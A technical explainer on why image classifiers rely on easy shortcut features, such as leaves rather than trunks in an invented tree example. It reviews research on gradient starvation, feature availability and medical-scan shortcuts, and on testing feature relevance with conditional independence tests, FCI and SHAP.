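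The order was already present in the untrained networks. With random weights, AlexNet's last convolutional layer let the probe recover colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network to predict which features it might use, since this takes little compute. For the tree classifier, that would mean running the photographs through the network before training and checking whether a probe detects leaves more easily than trunks.

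In another experiment, one feature matched the label perfectly while a second matched it only some of the time. After training, the second feature was usually no easier to recover from the network than before, and often harder. The strength of the correlation between the two features made little difference until they matched in 90% of the images, when the second became slightly easier to recover.

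A probe can recover a feature that the network doesn't use, so these results show what a network represents but don't directly show how it makes decisions. Another experiment in the same paper measured which features a network uses. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single layer of weights can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature, which needs several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched the label, trained a five-layer network, and then tested it on strings where only one of the two features was informative. When the easy feature matched 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the easy feature was wrong twice as often.

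The network was small and trained on 256 examples, so the 80% figure won't apply to photographs. But the result shows that a network doesn't always use the feature that predicts better.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied networks that must use both features. They trained a four-layer network to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd) through separate outputs. The network learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer's activity across examples. When they plotted the examples along the two directions of greatest variance, they saw two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

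The gap between the easy and hard features arose partly because the network learned the easy one first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network fully on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. It closed only when they also counted every pattern of inputs relevant to the hard feature, since a network can compute such a feature in many ways. They report similar biases in other architectures, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them.

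The size of a representation is a poor measure of how much a network relies on it. If a tree classifier contains a large leaf signal and a faint trunk signal, the trunk signal might still affect the output as much as the leaf signal does.

### Gradient starvation

The logistic classifier also shows why a feature whose weight falls behind tends not to catch up. Each weight's growth is proportional to g, the probability given to the wrong answer. At the start g is 0.5. Once a photograph of a whole tree scores 5, g is about 0.007, and the photograph changes the weights about 75 times more slowly than it did at the start. If the leaves produced most of that score, little error is left for the network to learn about trunks from.

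*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in frequency, where the most common slow the learning of the least common. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition, in which one feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. The tree example behaves in much the same way. If leaves and trunk both had strength 1, each would contribute 5 to a total score of 10. With leaves at strength 3, the leaves contribute 9 and the trunk only 1.

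Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and the training examples link them. Their proof treats the network as very wide and approximately linear. They also showed the effect in a small ReLU network, whose units output zero for any negative input, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the crescents. After a slight shift opened a gap just wide enough for a straight line, it used only the horizontal coordinate.

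In Colored MNIST, a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's colour usually matches the label in the training images, but it indicates the wrong label in 90% of the test images. An ordinarily trained network scored 23.7% on the test images, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. However, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the training label only 75% of the time, compared with about 85% for colour. Even a statistically ideal classifier would follow colour when the two conflict, so a network could score this low without preferring easy features.

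CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, provides better evidence. The label is hair colour, visible in the picture, but blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 averaged 94.6% accuracy but reached only 40.4% on its worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues designed a penalty on large scores to counteract starvation, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. That supports their explanation, although they tuned the penalty separately for each class.

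Starvation can also be useful when the test photographs contain the same strong feature as the training photographs. Ignoring weaker features may then protect a network from overfitting, which means learning patterns that appear in the training set only by chance.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves its result for a two-layer ReLU network without assuming that the network is approximately linear. Each input is a long string of 1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone helps predict it. A third entry matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network can use this entry on its own, which makes it the shortcut.

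Early in training, the shortcut and the true rule grow at similar percentage rates, but the shortcut has a large head start. Later, the confident predictions it produces suppress the growth of the true rule. If λ is small enough, the network gets almost all the ordinary examples right and almost all the exceptions wrong, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut weren't there.

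When exceptions are more common, the true rule can catch up. In simulations with 100 inputs, some of the network's units picked it up at around step 500. The network then divided into units that tracked the true rule and units that tracked the shortcut, and it never fully lost the shortcut. For a simplified model with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the true rule grows while the shortcut still dominates:

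R = 2λ(1 − λ) log[(1 − λ)/λ]

With 10% exceptions, R is 0.40. Set B's 200 exceptions to the leaf rule are about 2% of the photographs, which gives an R of 0.15. With 0.1% exceptions, R falls to 0.014, so catching up would take more than ten times as long as on Set B. Recognising a trunk is a different problem from comparing two inputs, so we can't use these numbers to predict how long a tree classifier needs to train. But they suggest that a few bare trees may have no visible effect until late in training.

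### Availability and predictivity

A feature that is stronger, easier to extract or more frequent has an advantage, regardless of how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) proposes separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it.

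Researchers generated data with a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was right 90% of the time or less. They amplified the shortcut to make it more available, then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. This comparison is necessary because even the best classifier relies somewhat on a less reliable feature if that feature carries extra information.

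When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied mainly on it even though it was less predictive than the other feature. Deeper networks and networks with nonlinear units such as ReLUs were more biased, whereas linear models were nearly unbiased.

That last result differs from the 9:1 split in the tree calculation, although both classifiers are linear, because the data differ. In these experiments the two features sometimes disagree, so one pair of weights fits best. A linear model trained for long enough will find that pair, and tripling a feature's strength just makes its weight a third as large. In the tree calculation the features never disagree, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit equally well, and the pair the model ends up with depends on the path training takes from zero weights. A linear classifier can therefore favour the stronger of two features that always appear together,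 but a deep network can do so even when they sometimes disagree.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off between availability and predictivity in a wide two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. Suppose leaves have an amplification of 3, trunks have an amplification of 1, and leaves predict the label 80% of the time. Trunks would then have to predict the label more than 99.4% of the time for the network to be more sensitive to them. The formula assumes that images within a class vary very little and only approximates the network's behaviour, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows that a network can rely more on an available feature than on a much more predictive one.

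A feature's availability in an image depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on it. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied on it too heavily, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the square did.

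The result also held for more natural pictures. Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. As the background became a better predictor during training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on those birds. An investigator could make the same changes to tree photographs, such as by shrinking the leaves or turning them grey.

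### When one of the features is perfect

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that standard training often fails to find a perfect feature even when one exists. They gave a model a stable feature that always matched the label and a stronger shortcut that matched it only most of the time. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly, with a loss of about one billionth, but did worse than guessing on test data where the shortcut no longer held. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions.

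Their explanation concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which for two classes is the logistic loss above. This loss keeps falling as correct scores grow, so training never quite finishes. In a linear model, the weights gradually approach the "max-margin" solution, the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least a set size in the right direction.

An invented variation on the tree data shows that the classifier with the smallest weights can rely on the wrong feature. Suppose there are 9,000 ordinary photographs and 100 of bare trees, with no canopies or hedges, so the trunk perfectly predicts the label. The strengths are still 3 for leaves and 1 for the trunk, and every photograph must score at least 1 in the right direction. A classifier that uses only the trunk needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. One that uses leaves needs a weight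 of only 1/3, or about 0.11 when squared. But it gives each bare tree a score of −1, and must raise that score by 2 by memorising details of the picture. If each photograph has 10,000 meaningless details of strength 1, memorising all 100 bare trees adds only about 0.04, for a total of 0.15, compared with 1 for the trunk. The solution with the smallest total also gives the trunk a little weight, but it still depends mostly on leaves and rejects any bare tree it hasn't seen before.

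A network can score 100% on the bare trees in its training set without learning anything about bare trees in general, so its training accuracy on a small group of images is poor evidence of which feature it uses.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, accept that the max-margin tendency contributes to the problem but deny that it is the only major cause. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error, a loss that penalises scores for being too large as well as too small and so doesn't push them ever higher. The training data form clusters, and most of the examples belong to the clusters where the shortcut holds. In the simplest case, where the clusters point in unrelated directions, the weight a network gives to a cluster's direction is

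w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1, and one cluster holds 95% of the data while another holds 5%. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of about ten to one. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. Without any variance both would be 1. So a large group dominates when the examples within each group vary a lot, as photographs do.

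Lim and colleagues also show that adding a very strong penalty on large scores to cross-entropy moves the boundary to where squared error would put it. This removes the max-margin tendency but not the advantage of the larger group. A penalty can still help without removing every cause, as Pezeshki and colleagues found on CelebA, but changing the loss alone can't be relied on to fix a tree classifier.

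They then measured availability in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, based on how closely a set of labels matches the patterns the network learns fastest. Labels that followed the shortcut scored higher than the true labels on both datasets. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by examining the network's predictions, so the match between the two is expected, but the availability scores are a separate measurement.

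### Evidence from medical scans and recent image models

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one, using images from a collection of more than 900 patients with breast cancer. They deliberately linked the label to another property. In one version, all the tumour slices came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all the others from 3-tesla scanners. In another, the tumour slices came from Caucasian patients and the rest from Asian patients. The validation images, which they used to choose the best model, had the same link, but the test images did not.

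| Property tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | Vision transformer, validation | Vision transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (smallest baseline) | 71% | 77% | 75% | 79% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Image flipped vertically | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

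All five properties were perfect predictors in training, so predictivity can't explain the large differences between them. The natural explanation is availability, since a flip or a change of scanner affects the whole image, whereas the type of surgery a patient will later have may leave little trace in a scan. The training sets also ranged from about 5,000 to 24,000 images, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. The field-strength and flipping results are much more reliable because Won and colleagues repeated both experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy rose to about 100% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while test accuracy stayed near 50%.

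People can't tell the 1.5-tesla images from the 3-tesla images by eye, so an investigator's impression of which features stand out is an unreliable guide to which ones a network can use. Leaves may look more prominent than trunks to us, but a trace of the camera could be even easier for the network to use.

The convolutional network and the vision transformer failed in almost the same way on these scans, even though the first builds up its analysis from small neighbouring patches and the second can relate distant patches from the start. Architecture seems to matter more elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared both types and a plain fully connected network on four standard sets of small images, and found that their tendency to use shortcuts differed. It also found that a small learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, favoured features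 that really belong to the class. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) recommends the opposite. Until someone explains the conflict, researchers can vary the learning rate in experiments but can't depend on it as a remedy.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares vision models trained on skewed data with models trained on clean data, layer by layer, to find where the shortcut arises. No single layer was responsible. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the later layers mostly by losing the core feature. If a tree classifier behaves similarly, its early layers might still respond to trunks while the later ones discard that information. This would affect repair, because some methods retrain only the last layer and need the neglected feature to reach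 it.

### What to expect of leaves and trunks

These results suggest that a network trained on Set A will rely more on leaves than on trunks. Leaves predict every label in the set, whereas the rule "call it a tree if a trunk is visible" is right 90% of the time because it misses the 1,000 canopies. Leaves are also probably easier to detect, since they cover more of a typical tree and most of them are green. The hypothesis is that the network will classify canopies as trees and reject most bare trees, but give a bare tree a slightly higher score than a similar scene without a trunk.

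The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that green separates trees from non-trees. If many of the non-trees in Set A are lawns or football pitches, it won't, and the network will need the shape or texture of leaves, which may be no easier to extract than a dark vertical trunk. Photographs taken close to the trunk would also reduce the leaves' advantage in size.

The availability hypothesis also leads to predictions that do not follow from the counts in Set A. A probe on the untrained network should recover leaves more accurately than trunks. Training on copies of the photographs with grey or smaller leaves should increase reliance on the trunk, even with the same number of photographs in each group. With Set B, accuracy on bare trees outside the training set should improve later than accuracy on whole trees, if it improves at all. Repeating the training from different random starting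 weights would help to separate these effects from chance. If most runs on the original Set A produced networks that accept bare oaks, the hypothesis would be wrong, even if leaves predict the label well.

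## Testing whether one feature screens off another

An investigator who suspects that a tree classifier relies on leaves can learn a lot from existing, unedited photographs. They need to test the data for whether the trunk helps predict the true label once the leaves are known, and separately test the model for whether the trunk changes the network's output while the leaves stay fixed.

### Does the trunk help predict the label?

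The commenter who came up with the tree example suggested fitting models on different sets of features and comparing them. Three models are enough for the invented photographs. Each picks the more likely label for every combination of the features it uses.

| Features used | Errors on Set A (invented) | Errors on Set B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk only | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,200 (9.8%) |
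| Leaves only | 0 | 200 of 10,200 (2.0%) |
| Trunk and leaves | 0 | 100 of 10,200 (1.0%) |

When a model already uses leaves as a feature, adding the trunk changes nothing on Set A, where leaves screen off the trunk, but halves the errors on Set B.

Counting errors misses changes in probability that leave the best guess the same. In a leafy photograph from Set B, a visible trunk raises the probability of "tree" from 91% to 100%, but "tree" was already the better guess. Mutual information captures these changes as well as those that alter the guess. In Set B, the trunk supplies 0.62 bits about the label on its own and about 0.09 bits once leaves are known. In Set A, the trunk supplies no information once leaves are known.

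Refitting is cheap with two features in a table but expensive with a large model and many features. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, proposed a measure that avoids it, called the conditional predictive impact (CPI). An analyst trains the model once and then swaps the feature for a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same relationship to the other features but carries no further information about the label. The CPI is the average increase in loss on test examples:

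CPI = average of [loss with the knockoff − loss with the real feature]

A paired t-test then shows whether the average is reliably above zero.

We can make a knockoff of the trunk feature in Set B by drawing a new value at random for each photograph, with a 78% chance of a trunk if leaves are visible and a 2% chance if they aren't. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With the knockoff, the model that uses both features makes about 296 errors instead of 100, because it rejects nearly all the bare trees and accepts about 98 non-trees that were given a false trunk. The CPI is 0.019. In Set A it is zero, because no leafless photograph is given a trunk and the model classifies every leafy one as a tree.

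The CPI for Set B is about twice the improvement in the table above. A model refitted without the trunk learns to predict from the other features, whereas the original model still relies on the trunk after its values are randomized. The two methods agree on whether the trunk adds information, but the sizes of their results aren't interchangeable.

Watson and Wright tested the CPI on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each, using four kinds of model. The CPI kept false alarms to about the intended 5%, while a refitting method produced too many when the model was a neural network and the data were nonlinear. But the CPI missed real effects when they fitted a linear model to nonlinear data. They warn that it is unreliable if the model fits poorly or the knockoffs are badly made. Good knockoffs can also be slow to make, taking 49 hours for a dataset of about 13,000 genes.

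People who select features for a model have long looked for the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. The commenter's claim that ordinary machine learning lacks the notion of screening off was therefore too strong. The Markov blanket is defined using only probabilities. In Set A it is leaves alone, and in Set B it is leaves and trunk.

Screening off can't determine the direction of causation. If A causes E by way of C, then C screens off A from E, but it also does so if E causes A by way of C. The direction is easier to determine when E is a network's output, because the photograph exists before the network produces the output, so the output can't have caused anything in the photograph.

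### Does the trunk change the output?

Take the leaf rule, with an output of 1 for "tree" and 0 for "non-tree". Its average outputs on the invented Set B are:

| Photographs | With trunk | Without trunk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| With leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Without leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trunk has no effect, although it looks decisive in the top row. Comparing photographs with the same leaf value closes both back-door paths in the causal graph.

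This worked because we knew that leaves were the thing to hold fixed. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that requires less knowledge, since it holds only the true label fixed. It rests on this causal graph, in which the question mark shows the arrow under test:

true label → training set → weights → prediction

true label → tested feature → (?) prediction

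true label → other features → prediction

By Reichenbach's principle, if two quantities are statistically dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction comes after the feature, so it can't cause the feature. In the graph, the true label is the only thing that could cause both. So if the feature and the prediction are still dependent among images with the same label, the feature must affect the prediction.

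The test uses only the feature's values, the labels and the network's outputs, so an investigator can run it without access to the network's weights. It also works for features that are hard to edit in isolation. For example, making a skin lesion less symmetrical would also change its area and the length of its border.

### Seven patterns that always appear together

Reimers and colleagues first tried the test on a task that resembles the tree problem. They generated 10,000 images, each showing a box or a cross with a little random noise in every pixel. Seven patterns, each three pixels by two, appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them could distinguish the classes. The network had a single filter the same size as the patterns, so it could learn only one of them, and the team could see which one from its weights.

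All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the output, with r² between 0.978 and 1.000. (An r² of 1 means a straight line predicts the output exactly.) When the team held the label fixed, only the pattern in the filter was still associated with the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98, so none was close to significant.

The test worked because of the noise. Every box contains all seven patterns, but the noise makes each pattern slightly stronger in some images than in others, and the output varies only with the noise in the pixels that the filter reads. If the team had recorded each pattern only as present or absent, every box would have had the same values, and the test would have been impossible.

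This happens in the invented Set A, where every tree has visible leaves and no non-tree does. With the label held fixed, the test would show no sign that leaves matter, even for a classifier that uses nothing else. An investigator should therefore record a graded measure, such as how much of the picture the leaves cover or how sharply the trunk stands out.

### Results on real photographs

Reimers and colleagues then tested two existing classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, on COCO. For each of the 80 object categories, they checked whether the object's area or position affected the classifier's score for that category. The table shows how many categories each feature was relevant for, at a strict significance level of 0.001.

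| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

The low numbers for horizontal position make sense, at least for ML-GCN, because its training included randomly mirrored images. The seven categories for which area seemed not to matter to ML-GCN are harder to interpret. Two of them, toasters and hairdryers, appear in fewer than 75 images each, while the average category appears in 1,267. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise these objects from their context. There may also have been too few images to reveal an effect of area.

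The result for vertical position has a different weakness, because holding the label fixed doesn't hold the object's size in the image fixed. Objects low in a photograph are often closer to the camera and therefore appear larger, so a classifier that responded only to size would also seem to respond to vertical position.

Reimers and colleagues also tested a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. Birdwatchers tell them apart by the yellow patches near the eyes and the white marking on the throat. The test found no sign that the area or colour of either feature affected the output. They conclude that the network uses something else, which is possible, but there were only 120 photographs. The test would also miss a network that checked only whether yellow patches were present, because their presence hardly varies within a species. It would miss leaves in Set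 A for the same reason.

The last experiment used images of skin lesions. Symmetry affected a classifier's score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but the test didn't detect an effect on its score for melanoma (p = 0.632).

### When the label isn't enough

The invented Set B shows how the test can wrongly flag a feature that the network ignores. Among the 5,100 photographs labelled "tree", the classifier that reads only leaves answers "tree" for 4,000 of the 4,100 that show a trunk and for all 1,000 that don't. A chi-squared test, which measures how far a table of counts departs from independence, gives 24.9. If the trunk and the answer were independent, a value that high would occur less than once in a million times. By this test, the trunk is therefore relevant, and it even seems to count slightly against "tree".

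The error comes from the graph, which links trunk and leaves only through the label because Reimers and colleagues define the "other features" as those independent of the tested one. But the way a photo is framed also links them. A close-up of the crown cuts off the trunk and is sure to show leaves, while a photo of a bare tree has to include the trunk for the tree to be recognisable.

Holding leaves fixed along with the label removes the error. The output is always 1 for trees with leaves and always 0 for bare trees, and the trunk makes no difference in either group. However, the investigator now has to know which other features to hold fixed, and the original test was attractive because it seemed to avoid that. Holding every available feature fixed isn't safe, because the network may detect trunks by their bark texture, and holding that texture fixed could then hide a real effect of the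 trunk.

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to classifiers that predict from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Because no single independence test is best for all data, they ran three, on 194 test images and eight features. The original classifier's output depended on the diameter of the cauliflower's head, the brightness of the image and the date of the photograph. A corrected version, which reverses predictions that seem unreliable, no longer depended on the date, and its accuracy was 88%, up from 72%.

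The date result is open to the same doubt as the trunk result in Set B. Cauliflowers grow from one date to the next, and the label records only whether a plant is ready, so a classifier that responded to maturity could seem to be using the date. The plant's leaves cover the head in the photographs, so the network must be responding to something visible that correlates with head size, but the test can't identify what that is.

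### Letting an algorithm draw the graph

A method that can detect omissions would help an investigator who can't be sure of having listed everything relevant. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) used one such method, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. People first label each image for a set of understandable features. FCI then infers a causal graph from those labels and the network's outputs.

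The algorithm starts by linking every variable to every other. It then runs many conditional-independence tests and deletes the link between any two variables that are independent once some of the others are known. The pattern of independences determines the arrowheads on the remaining links. Sani and colleagues added only one piece of background knowledge, that the output can't cause anything in the image.

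| Link between feature and output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output |
| feature ↔ output | The feature isn't a cause; something unlisted affects both |
| feature o→ output | The feature is a cause, or something unlisted affects both, or both are true |
| no link | Feature and output are independent given some of the listed features |

They demonstrated the method on 5,000 simulated images containing vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label. Rectangles were more common in images with circles or horizontal bars, so they were associated with the label without affecting it. They trained a ResNet-18, which reached 81% accuracy, then deliberately left circles off the list of features and ran FCI on the network's outputs.

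FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and drew a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the output. Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely. If rectangles affected the output, then among images with the same vertical bars, those with horizontal bars would have a different average output from those without. By construction, they don't. The association between rectangles and the output must therefore come from something else, here the circles, which FCI had no data on.

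A parked van could play the same role for the tree classifier, since it hides the trunk and leaves the crown visible. Suppose many of the photographed trees have vans in front of them, and the vans are otherwise unrelated to the trees and don't themselves affect the network. If the network uses trunks, it should score these trees differently from trees with visible trunks. If the scores don't differ, any association between trunks and scores has another source, even if leaves weren't listed as a feature. Given only trunks and outputs, FCI could draw nothing more informative than o→.

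### Birds and chest X-rays

For a test on real photographs, Sani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to sort birds into nine groups, with 87% accuracy. Each photograph came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers merged into 26 broader ones, partly because many combinations would otherwise have been rare or absent. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most often.

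They then did the same for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 239 images and seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. Three findings were consistently linked to the output: atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), infiltration, and effusion (fluid around the lung). All three are common in pneumonia patients, which reassured the team.

The X-ray result is weaker than it looks because the team's controls were X-rays whose reports listed no findings, so every image with one of the seven findings was a pneumonia image. A network that recognised the pneumonia images by a scanner mark would also have produced outputs associated with the findings. FCI can in principle detect that kind of confounding, but the team counted → and o→ links together, and an o→ link does not rule out confounding. The bird counts have the same limitation.

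Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true causal graph to check their results against. They suggest editing images to see whether the network's outputs change as the graph they inferred predicts.

Recent work still uses FCI, but more cautiously. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses it because it allows for hidden common causes, but treats the resulting links as hypotheses. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem of unlisted features by having language models propose features and label the data before FCI runs. This should produce a longer list, but it will still omit any feature that neither people nor language models think of.

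*FoundCause* (2026) provides the best evidence on how well FCI finds hidden common causes. It introduces a rival model trained on many causal-discovery problems and compares the two. In five partly simulated networks with important variables hidden, FCI was better than the new model at identifying pairs that shared a hidden cause, but its F1 score was only 0.20. With variables hidden at random in 14 benchmark datasets, FCI scored 0.06 and the new model 0.09. These scores somewhat understate FCI's performance, because they count pairs in which one variable also causes the other, and FCI never gives such pairs a double-headed arrow even when it works perfectly. A double-headed arrow between trunk and output is still a reason to look for a missing feature, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no feature is missing.

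### Features that almost never separate

Sani and colleagues assume that no listed feature always implies another. The invented Set A violates this assumption because a visible trunk always comes with visible leaves. Set B barely satisfies it, which has a drawback.

Suppose a network scores leafless photographs 0.05 higher on average when a trunk is visible, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across photographs. If the investigator uses all 100 bare trees and 5,000 other leafless photographs in Set B, the standard error of the difference is 0.02, and a test at the 5% level would detect the effect about 70% of the time. With a tenth of the photographs, including ten bare trees, the standard error is 0.064 and the chance of detection falls to about 12%.

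FCI is particularly vulnerable to such failures because it runs many tests, and the result of each can affect later steps. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that FCI's reliability depends heavily on the accuracy of these tests.

### Why the tests are hard to trust

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that more data alone can't remove the difficulty. Suppose we want to test whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z, with a false alarm rate of at most 5% whatever the true distribution is. At any sample size, such a test will also detect real dependence at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than a random guess.

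When Z is continuous, no two observations have exactly the same value of Z, so an analyst has to compare observations with similar values. The small remaining differences in Z can produce an association between X and Y that looks like real dependence. To tell the two apart, the analyst must assume something about how X and Y vary with Z, for example that they change smoothly.

Shah and Peters point out that the theorem doesn't apply if Z takes only two values. We can then run an ordinary independence test within each group and combine the results. If we record leaves only as present or absent, we can therefore test whether trunks and outputs are independent given leaves.

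But that record can be too coarse for the network. Suppose the network outputs the fraction of the picture covered by leaves, and that leaves cover 70% of a typical canopy photograph and 40% of a typical photograph of a whole tree (these numbers are invented). Among pictures with visible leaves, those showing a trunk then score 0.3 lower, although the trunk has no effect on the output. Recording the leaf area would fix the problem, but leaf area is continuous, so the theorem applies again.

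Shah and Peters offer a test whose assumptions are easier to judge, the generalised covariance measure. For the tree classifier, an analyst would use the leaf area to predict both the trunk's prominence and the network's output, then multiply the two prediction errors for each photograph. If the products average zero, the test finds no dependence. The test is valid as long as both predictions are accurate enough, which analysts know how to check. But the average may also be zero because effects cancel out, for example if a trunk raises the score for oaks and lowers it equally for palms. In Watson and Wright's simulations, the test detected almost nothing when the data were nonlinear.

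The tests also often fail in ordinary use, for reasons that worst-case theorems don't explain. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies a popular family of tests and traces many false alarms to errors in estimating how the variables depend on Z. It also finds that how a test compares values of Z matters more than people had realised. A suitable choice is necessary for detecting real effects but tends to increase false alarms.

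Shah and Peters note that one way around this problem is to know the distribution of X given Z. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) takes a related approach to image classifiers. It scores a network's internal representation of an image for concepts such as "trunk", and tests whether a concept affects the output when the scores for other concepts are known. The method assumes that one can sample realistic internal representations with given concept scores, so its results depend on the quality of those samples.

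### Why SHAP values split the credit

The commenter recommended combining causal tools with SHAP, a popular method for dividing a model's output among its features. SHAP starts from the model's average output and measures how the expected output changes as the features' values are revealed one at a time. A feature's credit is the average change from revealing its value, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features.

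The result depends on what we assume about the features whose values aren't yet known. Suppose we give the classifier that uses only leaves a photograph of a whole tree from the invented Set A. Its average output is 0.5 and its output for this photograph is 1, so we have a difference of 0.5 to divide between the trunk and the leaves. If we first learn that a trunk is visible, we know that leaves are too, because they always appear with a trunk. The expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, and we credit the trunk with the full 0.5. If we learn about the leaves first, we credit them with all of it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

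*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an almost identical example to argue that this version of SHAP is mistaken. That version fills in unknown features from their conditional distribution, given the known ones, so it credits a feature for what it reveals about other features. The paper argues for using the marginal distribution instead, which ignores the known features. The chance of leaves then stays at 50% even when a trunk is known to be present, so the expected output doesn't change and the trunk gets no credit. Using the marginal distribution corresponds to intervening on the model's input, which is what the model question is about.

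Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it with conditional distributions but used marginal ones because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from trying to bring this approximation closer to the conditional definition.

The choice matters for telling two classifiers apart. The table compares the leaf reader with a classifier that outputs "tree" if it detects a trunk or leaves, again for a whole tree in Set A.

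| Classifier (invented) | Distribution | Credit to leaves | Credit to trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only | conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leaves only | marginal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trunk or leaves | conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trunk or leaves | marginal | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two classifiers look the same when the calculation uses conditional distributions. They look different when it uses marginal distributions, but it then includes inputs with a trunk and no leaves, which Set A doesn't contain. Critics of marginal methods object that a model's behaviour on such unfamiliar inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on normal ones. But the unfamiliar inputs matter if the concern is how the model handles oaks that have lost their leaves in winter.

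SHAP also has a more basic limitation with photographs, because people usually apply it to pixels. When Sani and colleagues tried it on their bird classifier, it highlighted parts of the bird but couldn't separate wing shape from wing pattern, which occupy the same pixels.

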